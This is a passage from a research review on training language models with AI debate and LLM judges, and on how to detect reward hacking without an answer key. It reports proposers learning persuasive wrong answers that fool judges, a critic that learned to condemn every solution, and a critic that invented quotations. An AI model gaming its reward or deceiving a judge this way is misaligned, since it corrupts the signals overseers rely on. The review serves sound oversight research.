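### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

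Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar, concurrent experiment by another team. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and its main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an easier set of contest questions. The team compared judge-only training and answer-key reward with two forms of debate. One had a single critique, and the other added a rebuttal and gave the critic the last word.

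The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended up between judge-only training and answer-key reward on accuracy, as the team had hoped. But after about fifty training steps of the longer debate, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply, even as the proposer's accuracy kept rising. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge was rejecting more and more correct answers.

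This is possible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Let *t* be the true acceptance rate, *f* the false acceptance rate, and *p* the share of correct answers among the model's attempts at one question. The average reward for that question is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The Qwen team's algorithm subtracted this average from each reward before updating the model, which leaves

for a correct answer: (1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)

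for a wrong answer: −*p*(*t* − *f*)

Correct answers become more likely whenever *t* is larger than *f*, even when both are small. The invented figures below show how much worse the verdicts can get before that stops happening.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Correct answers accepted | 63 (90%) | 24 (30%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
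| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 43% |
| Judge MCC | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Advantage of a correct answer, *t* − *f* | 0.60 | 0.25 |

By the end, the judge is wrong more often than right. A correct answer is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to be correct, though the signal is weaker and learning will be slower. Judge accuracy hides this because most answers are correct and the judge now rejects most of them. Judge MCC hides it less. Writing *a* for the proposer's accuracy and *q* for the share of answers the judge accepts,

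MCC = (*t* − *f*) × √[*a*(1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))]

so the MCC is positive exactly when correct answers do better on average. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point in general terms: the judge's accuracy need not rise for the proposer to improve, as long as the verdicts remain informative on average.

The reasoning fails if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything. Then *t* and *f* are both zero, every answer earns the same reward, and the reward no longer favors accurate answers. This may be part of what happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits. Because the proposer and critic share weights, what the model learns as a critic could also make its solutions worse.

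Even when the average gap between *t* and *f* is positive, some wrong answers may beat some correct ones. In judge-only training, the model can find the wrong answers that the judge accepts and produce them more often, as it did with the secretary's letters, so the false acceptance rate rises and accuracy falls. A critic that attacks everything mainly lowers the true acceptance rate, which weakens the reward without making any wrong answer more attractive. Kenton and colleagues' misleading critic seems to have had this effect too, since it made verdicts worse while the proposer's peak accuracy stayed about the same.

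The Qwen experiment is weak evidence about how well debate works. The team published results for only one random seed and put more effort into the debate prompts than the judge-only training prompts. With a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge was almost perfect at the start. Kenton and colleagues add that the debater could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the team limited the length of the debater's reasoning. The clearest result, which one run is enough to show, is that verdicts and answers can move in opposite directions.

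### Selecting the most convincing answer

Arcadia Alignment's simulation imitates training by best-of-*n* selection from its pool of solutions. A program draws *n* answers at random from the pool and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. If the pool holds *N* answers and *r* is an answer's rank, with *N* the best, the probability of keeping it is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 1, each has a 2% chance of being picked. With *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance, and with *n* = 20 about 33%. Raising *n* imitates more training. If there is a critic, the program can apply the same formula to the critiques, favouring those that most reduce the judge's confidence in the solution.

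Arcadia Alignment ran this on 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (formal proofs in Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. A full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question, which helps explain the small number of questions.

Selecting for the judge's approval alone raised the proposer's win rate on all three sets, but accuracy rose only on the visual puzzles, by about 20 points, and fell on programming and proofs. With a critic, selection raised accuracy and lowered the win rate on those two sets, so the judge was approving fewer wrong solutions. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

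Some of this might come from the extra text that a debate produces, so Arcadia Alignment also let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but longer thinking did better on proofs. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

Choosing the harshest critiques was barely better than using an ordinary one. On the ten programming problems, selecting more strongly helped on five and hurt on at least one. Where it helped, the better critiques included a specific input that makes the program fail.

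In one problem, the task was to find how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A wrong solution used a simple formula. One critique failed to find a counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 0.59 chance of being right. A harsher critique tested the formula on a network with one point on either side of the start, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. That verdict was correct, but the critique was partly wrong. The formula does fail on this network, where it gives 6, but the critique put the true average at 4. The true average is 5, made up of one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other side.

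In a follow-up comment on the post, a member of the team separated two effects of having more critiques. The program can average the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, or it can pick the critique that lowers the score most. Averaging helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique made little difference except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Ranking solutions by average score and by lowest score can give different results. In an invented example, the judge scores a correct solution at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 after three critiques, the last of them misleading, and scores a wrong solution at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correct solution has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.50, but the wrong one has the higher minimum, 0.4 against 0.2. The lowest score is the better guide only when the critique that produced it found a real flaw.

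Unlike training, selection from a pool cannot find behaviour that the model almost never shows, and it treats each question separately, so no trick can spread from one question to the next. Kenton and colleagues' runs on fewer problems suggest that tricks do spread this way. The simulation may therefore understate how badly judge-only training goes wrong and how valuable a critic that learns would be.

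### Does the critic need training?

The experiments disagree about whether the critic has to learn along with the proposer.

| Experiment | Debater and judge | Critic | Proposer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, main runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class; Flash Lite | Trained with the proposer | Two points above judge-only at the peak, and no later collapse |
| Kenton and colleagues, preliminary runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class; Flash Lite | Frozen | No better than judge-only |
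| Qwen team | Qwen3-30B; Llama 3.1 8B | Trained with the proposer | Above judge-only |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Qwen3.6-35B | Prompted, no selection | Generally above judge-only |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Qwen3.6-35B | Selected for harshness | About the same as without selection |

Kenton and colleagues conclude from their experiments with frozen critics that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. Arcadia Alignment finds that a prompted critic is enough on most questions, but says its results are inconclusive because the measurements get noisier as selection gets stronger. The Qwen team did not compare its trained critic with a frozen one.

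Part of the explanation may be how much better the critic was than the judge before any training. Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training on five pairs of models. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and wrong answers equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the pairs without a benefit, the judge checked much less once there was a critic and took the critic's objection as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

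Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably had such an advantage over Arcadia Alignment's judges from the start, leaving little for further selection to add. Kenton and colleagues' debater began slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems. If it was also no better at spotting errors, an untrained critic of that quality would have helped the judge little. The debater learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues trained it with the key, which suggests that it had an ability that only training brought out. However, their frozen critics were separate ready-made models, and the researchers do not say how good these were at finding errors.

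A much stronger debater does not guarantee better verdicts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. People improved from 41% to 58%. Neither side was trained to win, so the results only describe the starting point of training, but they suggest that the same debater could help one judge and harm another.

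The number of critiques per solution also differs. Arcadia Alignment could score each solution against many critiques, which reduces the effect of any one good or bad critique. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times but showed it only one critique of each solution. The quality of each critique matters more when a single one decides the reward. Training the critic is one way to address this, and averaging over several critiques from an untrained critic might be another.

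How strongly the proposer is optimised may matter most. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic could become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit the prompted critic, and that its simulation may not have reached that point. A frozen critic is part of a fixed system for assigning rewards, and Kenton and colleagues think strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward eventually finds its flaws. A critic that learns can respond to the proposer's new tricks, but it can also learn tricks of its own, as it did in the Qwen run and in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

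No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations. Doing so would require full training runs with the same judge and learning rate, some with a trained critic and others with a capable frozen critic that writes several critiques of each solution. The runs would have to continue well past the point where judge-only training peaks, because any advantage from training the critic should appear there.

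## What is lost when no answer key exists?

A developer who trains on questions without an answer key can run the same debates and collect the same verdicts as the published experiments, but the main figure available is the reward.

### One known quantity, three unknown ones

The judge accepts some answers because they are correct and others by mistake. Let *a* be the proposer's accuracy, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. Leaving aside the penalties for form,

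reward = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same equation for the scores that language models give when grading other models. The developer knows only the left side, because measuring each quantity on the right requires an answer key.

In the first batch of 100 answers described earlier, accuracy was 0.70, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the reward was 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72. Suppose the reward then rises to 0.85. Here are two of the many ways this could happen:

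| | Accuracy | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Reward | Reward minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| After, if answers improved | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| After, if answers got worse | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.25 |

The judge accepted 85 answers, but without an answer key that total doesn't show whether the answers improved or got worse. If they improved, 81 of the 85 were correct and 4 were wrong. If they got worse, 57 were correct and 28 were wrong.

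Before training, the developer might use a subject that has a key to measure how often the judge accepts correct answers (*t*) and wrong ones (*f*). Solving the equation for accuracy then gives (reward − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), which is (0.85 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 0.92. This estimate is close to the truth if the answers improved during training and far too high if they got worse. The acceptance rates can change during training because the proposer is learning which wrong answers the judge accepts.

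A judge with fixed error rates would be much less of a problem. Lee and colleagues work through an example with the same error rates as the judge in the first batch. The judge's score overstates accuracy when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and understates it when more are. But the score still rises whenever accuracy does, so a developer could at least use it to tell whether accuracy was rising or falling.

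There is a limit to how much the reward can overstate accuracy. Subtracting *a* from both sides of the equation gives

reward − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × (1 − *t*)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts, and the second is the share that are correct but that it rejects. The difference is largest, at 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts everything. A proposer that is right 90% of the time can look at most ten points better than it is, while one that is right 20% of the time can look eighty points better. The reward can therefore be most misleading on the hardest questions, which are the ones debate is intended for.

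With two players, the reward can also stay constant while accuracy changes. The reward is 0.72 if the proposer is right on 80% of questions and the judge accepts 85% of correct and 20% of wrong answers. It is also 0.72 if the proposer is right on 60% and the judge accepts 90% of correct and 45% of wrong answers. In judge-only training, a rising reward at least shows that something has changed, but in debate the critic's progress can offset the proposer's. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about win rates, which is why they set checkpoints from different stages of a run against each other. Those matches show which checkpoint wins in front of the judge, but not whether a stronger critic is finding more errors or inventing more of them.

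### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far reward and accuracy can diverge, using Qwen3 models and questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The method, which Zhou calls self-play, is a form of judge-only training because the same model writes and judges the answers, with no critic.

In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 128 questions and then grades them without seeing the reference answers. The program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and applies direct preference optimisation, which makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. After training, a checker compares the model's answers to separate test questions with the dataset's reference answers, which never appear in a prompt or affect the reward.

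Zhou also made the model answer without reasoning first. This kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to work on.

After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted on the 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20. Without the hidden answer key, the model would have appeared to improve from fairly good to excellent. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of correct and wrong answers gives the starting pass rate: 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge ended up accepting 91% of wrong answers.

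To test whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou ran the same algorithm but rewarded exact matches to the answer key. The pass rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflation. The small gain also suggests that a model answering without reasoning could not improve much in two rounds, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is probably due in part to the setup.

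The inflation was much smaller when the model was more accurate to begin with.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible overstatement | Observed overstatement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
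| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The limit follows from arithmetic, since a pass rate cannot exceed 1, although Zhou presents it as a prediction that could have failed. The informative result is how close the low-accuracy runs came to the limit. Zhou calculates the limit from accuracy before training, which is reasonable here because accuracy hardly changed. In Kenton and colleagues' judge-only runs, accuracy peaked and then fell, so the largest possible overstatement grew as training continued.

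Low accuracy can also arise naturally. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, with reasoning allowed, and then judge its own programs. Choosing the program the model judged best, instead of one at random, raised the overstatement from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%.

The effect was less consistent when Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma 3 12B. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer could not have predicted which would go wrong.

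### The same errors fool other judges

To test whether the model had merely learned the quirks of its own judging, Zhou showed the answers to other models, including larger ones and ones from other companies, without any further training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
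| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the model itself was the only judge involved in the training. If the three judges in the last row had made their mistakes independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 48% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). They actually accepted 55% unanimously, which indicates that the same answers tend to fool all of them. This limits how well several judges can serve as an alarm.

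Rewarding the model only when all three judges approved did not help either. The model learned to satisfy all three, and they came to accept 73% of its wrong answers. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when unsure. Zhou then required the judge, which could see the proposer's answer throughout, to write down its own answer before making any comparison and to accept the proposer's answer only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate on the same 128 questions fell to 1.2%.

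Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a judge that sees a plausible answer is drawn toward it. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed the share of those problems it gets wrong, which was about 7%. A judge that accepts 72% of wrong answers must be relying on the answer it was shown. This test requires an answer key, because it depends on how often the judge solves the problems correctly.

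The remedy also worked in training. Zhou replaced the reward with the verdict of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposer's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, as might be expected, since rewarding exact matches had produced only a small gain.

These results may not carry over to the conditions that debate is meant for, because a strong judge was in effect supervising a weak proposer. The judge solved 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, while the same model, as a proposer without reasoning, got about 21% right. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more thinking, and the rest from the judge's independence.

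On the programming problems, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the overstatement from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the weaker 1.7B judge, because most of the 1.7B judge's own solutions were wrong. Kenton and colleagues' judge solves about two thirds of its problems, so the guarantee would allow it to accept roughly a third of the wrong answers, and probably more, since the proposer tends to fail on the harder problems.

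A judge that accepts only answers matching its own gives no reward for a correct answer it could not have found itself, although debate is supposed to let a judge recognise such answers. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it does not suit summaries or research plans. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and adds that the experiments did not test debate, a separate mechanism in which an opponent can expose an error.

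### When to stop training

Judge-only training produces its most accurate model partway through the run, and the reward does not show when. Kenton and colleagues write that without labels, a developer cannot tell when reward hacking begins or which checkpoint to keep.

The problem also affects some methods that reward a model for signals from its own output, such as its confidence, and so need neither an answer key nor a separate judge. *No Free Lunch* (2025) compares several such signals and reports that performance improves at first, then declines as training continues. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) similarly reports that, with one of these methods, accuracy on the training questions rose early and later dropped substantially.

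Kenton and colleagues got around this by using the key when they reported their results. For each run, they found the point where a cautious estimate of accuracy on held-out problems was highest, then pooled the answers from around those points. This gave the 72.6% for judge-only training and 74.7% for debate reported earlier. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because they used the same held-out answers to help choose the checkpoint and to score it.

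A developer without an answer key could not have picked those checkpoints and would most likely use the last one. Comparing peaks therefore makes judge-only training look better than it would in practice, because it later lost accuracy while debate mostly kept it. By the end of the runs, the gap was more than two points. Kenton and colleagues value a lasting plateau more than a higher peak for this reason, since the stopping point matters much less if accuracy stays near its best.

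Debate's lead at the peak is also less certain than the 99.9% reported earlier suggests, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If a problem has *m* answers and the correlation between them is ρ, a standard correction divides the number of answers by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose, using invented values, that each problem has eight answers and their correlation is 0.5. The divisor is then 4.5, so 4,500 answers would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Applying this divisor to the published intervals would lower the probability from 99.9% to about 92%, which would still favour debate, but much less decisively.

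*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand what speakers imply, chooses a checkpoint without an answer key. It scores every checkpoint on freshly generated questions, using the same judge that set the training reward, and keeps the highest scorer. This guards against memorised questions, but not against tricks that also fool the judge on new ones. In judge-only training, where the reward keeps rising, this rule would tend to pick a checkpoint near the end, after accuracy has fallen. In debate, it might pick the checkpoint where the critic was weakest.

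*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns against relying on the reward to choose a checkpoint, because checkpoints that look strong during training can do poorly afterwards. It proposes combining the rewards in the training log with the model's uncertainty about each answer. This may work well when the rewards are accurate, but if they come from a judge that the proposer has learned to fool, the log also contains the judge's mistakes.

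A checkpoint can be selected without the reward by comparing its answers with those of other checkpoints. This method needs only a set of questions and looks for a checkpoint whose answers agree with the others. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares this signal with labelled validation answers for models that learn by imitating examples. In a judge-only run whose accuracy peaks early, most checkpoints come from after the peak. If those checkpoints have learned the same convincing mistakes, the method will favour one of them.

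These rules would matter less if debate's plateau holds outside the experiment. Kenton and colleagues say that debate appears to plateau "at least in our setting", and they could see this only because they had a key. The plateau also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Someone training a model to summarise long documents might need longer critiques to explain a subtle omission, but without a key they couldn't check whether accuracy still held after relaxing the limit.

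### Comparing protocols

The previous experiments settled many design choices by comparing accuracy. Without a key, researchers can compare the judge's scores instead, but these can rank two models in the wrong order.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but two LLM judges estimated that it was lower, by 12.7 points for Mistral Large and 11.5 points for Gemma 4 31B. Both 95% intervals for the difference lay entirely below zero, and more questions would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

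The judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, the difference between the true and false acceptance rates was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. On mathematics questions, both judges placed Gemma about four points behind Qwen, although the two models were actually within half a point of each other.

Debate protocols are harder to compare than models because they also change what the judge reads. A critic normally makes the judge less willing to accept an answer, so a lower reward under debate is weak evidence that the answers are worse. A developer who compared rewards in Kenton and colleagues' main runs would have chosen judge-only training.

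A developer could also copy the protocol from a published experiment, but the best protocol varies with the judge and the setting. Adding a rebuttal helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but made no difference to their standard one. In Arcadia Alignment's simulations, more rounds of debate helped in settings where optimising against the judge had led the proposer to exploit it. Without an answer key, a developer would find it hard to tell whether a new subject is one of those settings.

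### Which mistake the judge is making

A judge can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and these errors need different fixes. In judge-only training, the judge mainly accepted too many wrong answers, and adding a critic helped. In the debates with Qwen3-30B, the judge began to reject too many correct ones because the critic had learned to attack everything.

Without an answer key, the reward alone does not show whether the proposer is giving wrong answers or the judge is rejecting correct ones. In the invented late stage of training described earlier, the reward was 0.25. The proposer was right 80% of the time, but the judge accepted only 30% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. The reward would also be 0.25 if the proposer were right 25% of the time and the judge accepted 85% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. If the proposer is mostly right, the developer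 should restrain the critic. If it is mostly wrong, the critic is working as intended, and restraining it would remove the pressure on the proposer to improve.

Wells, Velja and colleagues, who ran the Qwen debates, found the mistake by measuring how often the judge rejected correct answers (*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026). They then read the transcripts to learn why. In the longer debates, the critic would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then condemn it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that the critic's objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Both proposals target false rejections and would do little about a judge that accepts too many wrong answers.

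Without an answer key, researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separately. Even with a key, overall accuracy alone can hide the direction of the judge's mistakes, so *When does debate help a weak judge* scores the two kinds of answer separately. It notes that a lone debater can make a judge more inclined to agree, which improves the judge's accuracy on correct answers and worsens it on wrong ones.

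### Evidence that debate works in a new subject

Kenton and colleagues consider the most critical open question to be whether debate's benefits extend to subjects without verifiable answers. A developer cannot answer this by running debates in such a subject, because the results cannot be checked. The case for using debate there has to rest on experiments in subjects with verifiable answers, and on reasons to think the two kinds of subject are similar enough.

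Those experiments may give too favourable a picture. In subjects with answer keys, people can usually check an argument step by step, which probably helps a judge too. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones where no objective answer exists.

Mathematics may also understate what debate can do. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, exposing a flawed step does not settle the verdict, because the judge has to rule on the final answer. In a task judged on the quality of the reasoning, identifying the flaw could be enough. Nobody has yet trained debaters on such a task and measured the result well enough to say which effect is larger.

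In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that on tasks with no answer key, a more powerful judge kept out of training could be used in place of the truth. This would take little compute to try, but in Zhou's results, Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the much smaller Qwen3-4B had learned to write. Qwen3-14B assessed each answer only briefly. A judge that solved each problem first might have rejected most of them, but only if it could solve the problems and there was a definite answer to compare. Open-ended research often has no such answer, so the developer would need some other reason to trust the stronger judge.

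## Which signs of drift can be read without an answer key?

Besides the reward, a debate run leaves critiques of varying length, the judge's written replies, and a series of checkpoints that can play against each other. None of these records shows whether an answer is true, but researchers have used some of them to tell that a run was going wrong.

### Lopsided debates

The critic's win rate is the share of the judge's votes that go against the proposer. Before Kenton and colleagues introduced word limits, the critic won almost every debate. They attribute this to the judge's bias toward long text.

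The win rate alone doesn't show whether the proposer or the critic is at fault. Either way, a developer would have to intervene, because training has nothing to reinforce when the proposer loses no matter what it writes.

A smaller imbalance is harder to interpret. In the Qwen debates described earlier, the critic learned to condemn every solution, which must have raised its win rate, but the proposer was still becoming more accurate. A developer who stopped training as soon as the critic pulled ahead would have missed some of that improvement.

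Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The limits don't cover the proposer's solution or either side's private reasoning, so a critic can still think at length before writing a short objection. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

Some errors take more than the critic's 150 words to explain. One sentence is enough to point out that letter 9 may already have been typed, but a subtle mistake spread over several steps of a proof may need a page. Kenton and colleagues want to find a way to balance the game without this limit, or judges strong enough to make it unnecessary.

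The limits also make the win rate less useful as a warning sign, because a critic can mislead the judge in a few words. The critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, which was easily swayed.

### Matches between checkpoints

Once the game is balanced, the win rate can stay level while both players change. To see those changes, Kenton and colleagues took a run with a 100-word limit and matched each checkpoint against opponents saved 5% of the run earlier and later. The invented grid below shows how to read the results. Each number is the proposer's win rate.

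| | Proposer at 10% of training | Proposer at 15% | Proposer at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 10% of training | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Critic at 15% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Critic at 20% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

During training, each proposer plays only the critic from the same moment, so the log would contain only the diagonal of the table, where the proposer's win rate is always 0.60. But the full table shows that both players are improving at the same rate, because the proposer wins more often along each row, where the critic is fixed, and less often down each column, where the proposer is fixed.

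In the real grid, the proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After those points, Kenton and colleagues saw no consistent progress by either side and no clear cycling. Cycling happens when a player learns to beat its current opponent but forgets how to beat an older one, as in rock-paper-scissors. Matches between neighbouring checkpoints could make a slow cycle look like steady progress, since each checkpoint would beat the one before it. To detect the cycle, a developer would also need to match early checkpoints against late ones.

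Arnesen and colleagues ranked debaters with a tournament in which every debater faced every other. Both sides have the same role, so one ranking is enough. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping answers, and a debater won if the judge's confidence in it averaged more than 50% over the two debates. This prevents a debater from winning just because it had the easier answer to defend. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The fully trained debater beat the version from before self-play 82.5% of the time.

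Grids and tournaments can help a developer decide when to stop training, because continuing costs money and may bring little benefit once neither side is improving.

Stable play means only that neither side is finding new ways to win with the same judge. If the judge favours a confident tone, both sides could end up sounding confident about everything, and the grid would look the same as if they had settled into honest argument. In debates with the weakened judge and a rebuttal, both players did learn to argue very emphatically. The proposer's accuracy held up well there, but we could not have learned that from the matches.

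### Changes in the text

The judge's replies are a useful sign of drift because its weights never change. If it starts to respond differently to the same questions, the cause must be a change in what it reads. In Kenton and colleagues' judge-only runs, the judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. It repeated the proposer's steps and accepted claims that the proposer had not justified. In debate training, the judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

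A developer could easily plot the length of these replies, but replies can get shorter for several reasons. For example, clearer solutions might take fewer words to check. With the weakened judge, replies became shorter under every protocol, including debate with a rebuttal, the protocol that best protected accuracy.

The debaters' habits also change. In judge-only training, the proposer learned to add text that was aimed at influencing the verdict and had no bearing on the mathematics. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. A simple program could count these cases. Kenton and colleagues did not see the same habits late in debate training with the standard judge, although the proposer still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

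Counting the critic's concessions is another check that needs no answer key. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. If the critic objects to everything, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected, and the verdict depends on whether the judge can check the objection.

Some dishonesty is also easy to verify. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution. A program can detect this without knowing the right answer by searching the solution for the quoted words. This search would not catch lies about the mathematics.

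Arnesen and colleagues counted how much debaters quoted from a story the judge could not see. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words than before self-play. Lone debaters quoted 70% fewer, though the results varied so much that this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from the first. More quotation gave the judge more evidence, which fits the rise in judge accuracy. But the debater defending the wrong answer also learned to quote more, so a high count is weak evidence about any single debate.

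What counts as a bad sign depends on the task. Longer critiques were a bad sign in the mathematics debates, while more quoted text was a good sign in the reading debates. Researchers could tell good signs from bad because they could compare the text with the accuracy figures. Kenton and colleagues also say they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking are prevented by debate.

Text can look normal while answers get worse. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. A developer scanning for odd phrases or growing length would have missed these errors.

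### A second judge

If a model has learned tricks that work only on the judge it trained with, it should win less often with another judge. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, as a second judge. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters who faced an opponent and 0.51 for lone debaters. They infer that the first group had learned generally useful ways to argue, while lone debaters had partly learned what appealed to one judge. Judge accuracy, measured against the answer key, supports this reading because it rose only with debate training.

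A correlation measures whether two judges' win rates rise and fall together across checkpoints, not whether the rates are at similar levels. If three checkpoints win 40%, 50% and 60% of debates before one judge and 20%, 25% and 30% before another, the correlation is exactly 1, although each checkpoint wins half as often before the second judge. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the judges agree on individual debates. Both of Arnesen and colleagues' judges were GPT-4 models from OpenAI, which may share weaknesses.

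Zhou's results show how such a test can fail. Accuracy stayed near 20%, but other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The published acceptance rates can be used to calculate what each judge would have reported to a developer who had no answer key.

| Judge | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 72% | 92% |
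| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% |

Scores from all five judges would have shown an improvement, and those from the largest, Qwen3-14B, would have shown most of the gain. Only Llama's score gives much reason for suspicion, since it rose by 5 points while the training judge's rose by 20. A widening gap between judges is therefore worth investigating, but a narrow gap is weak evidence that there is no drift. A developer could not have known in advance to watch Llama.

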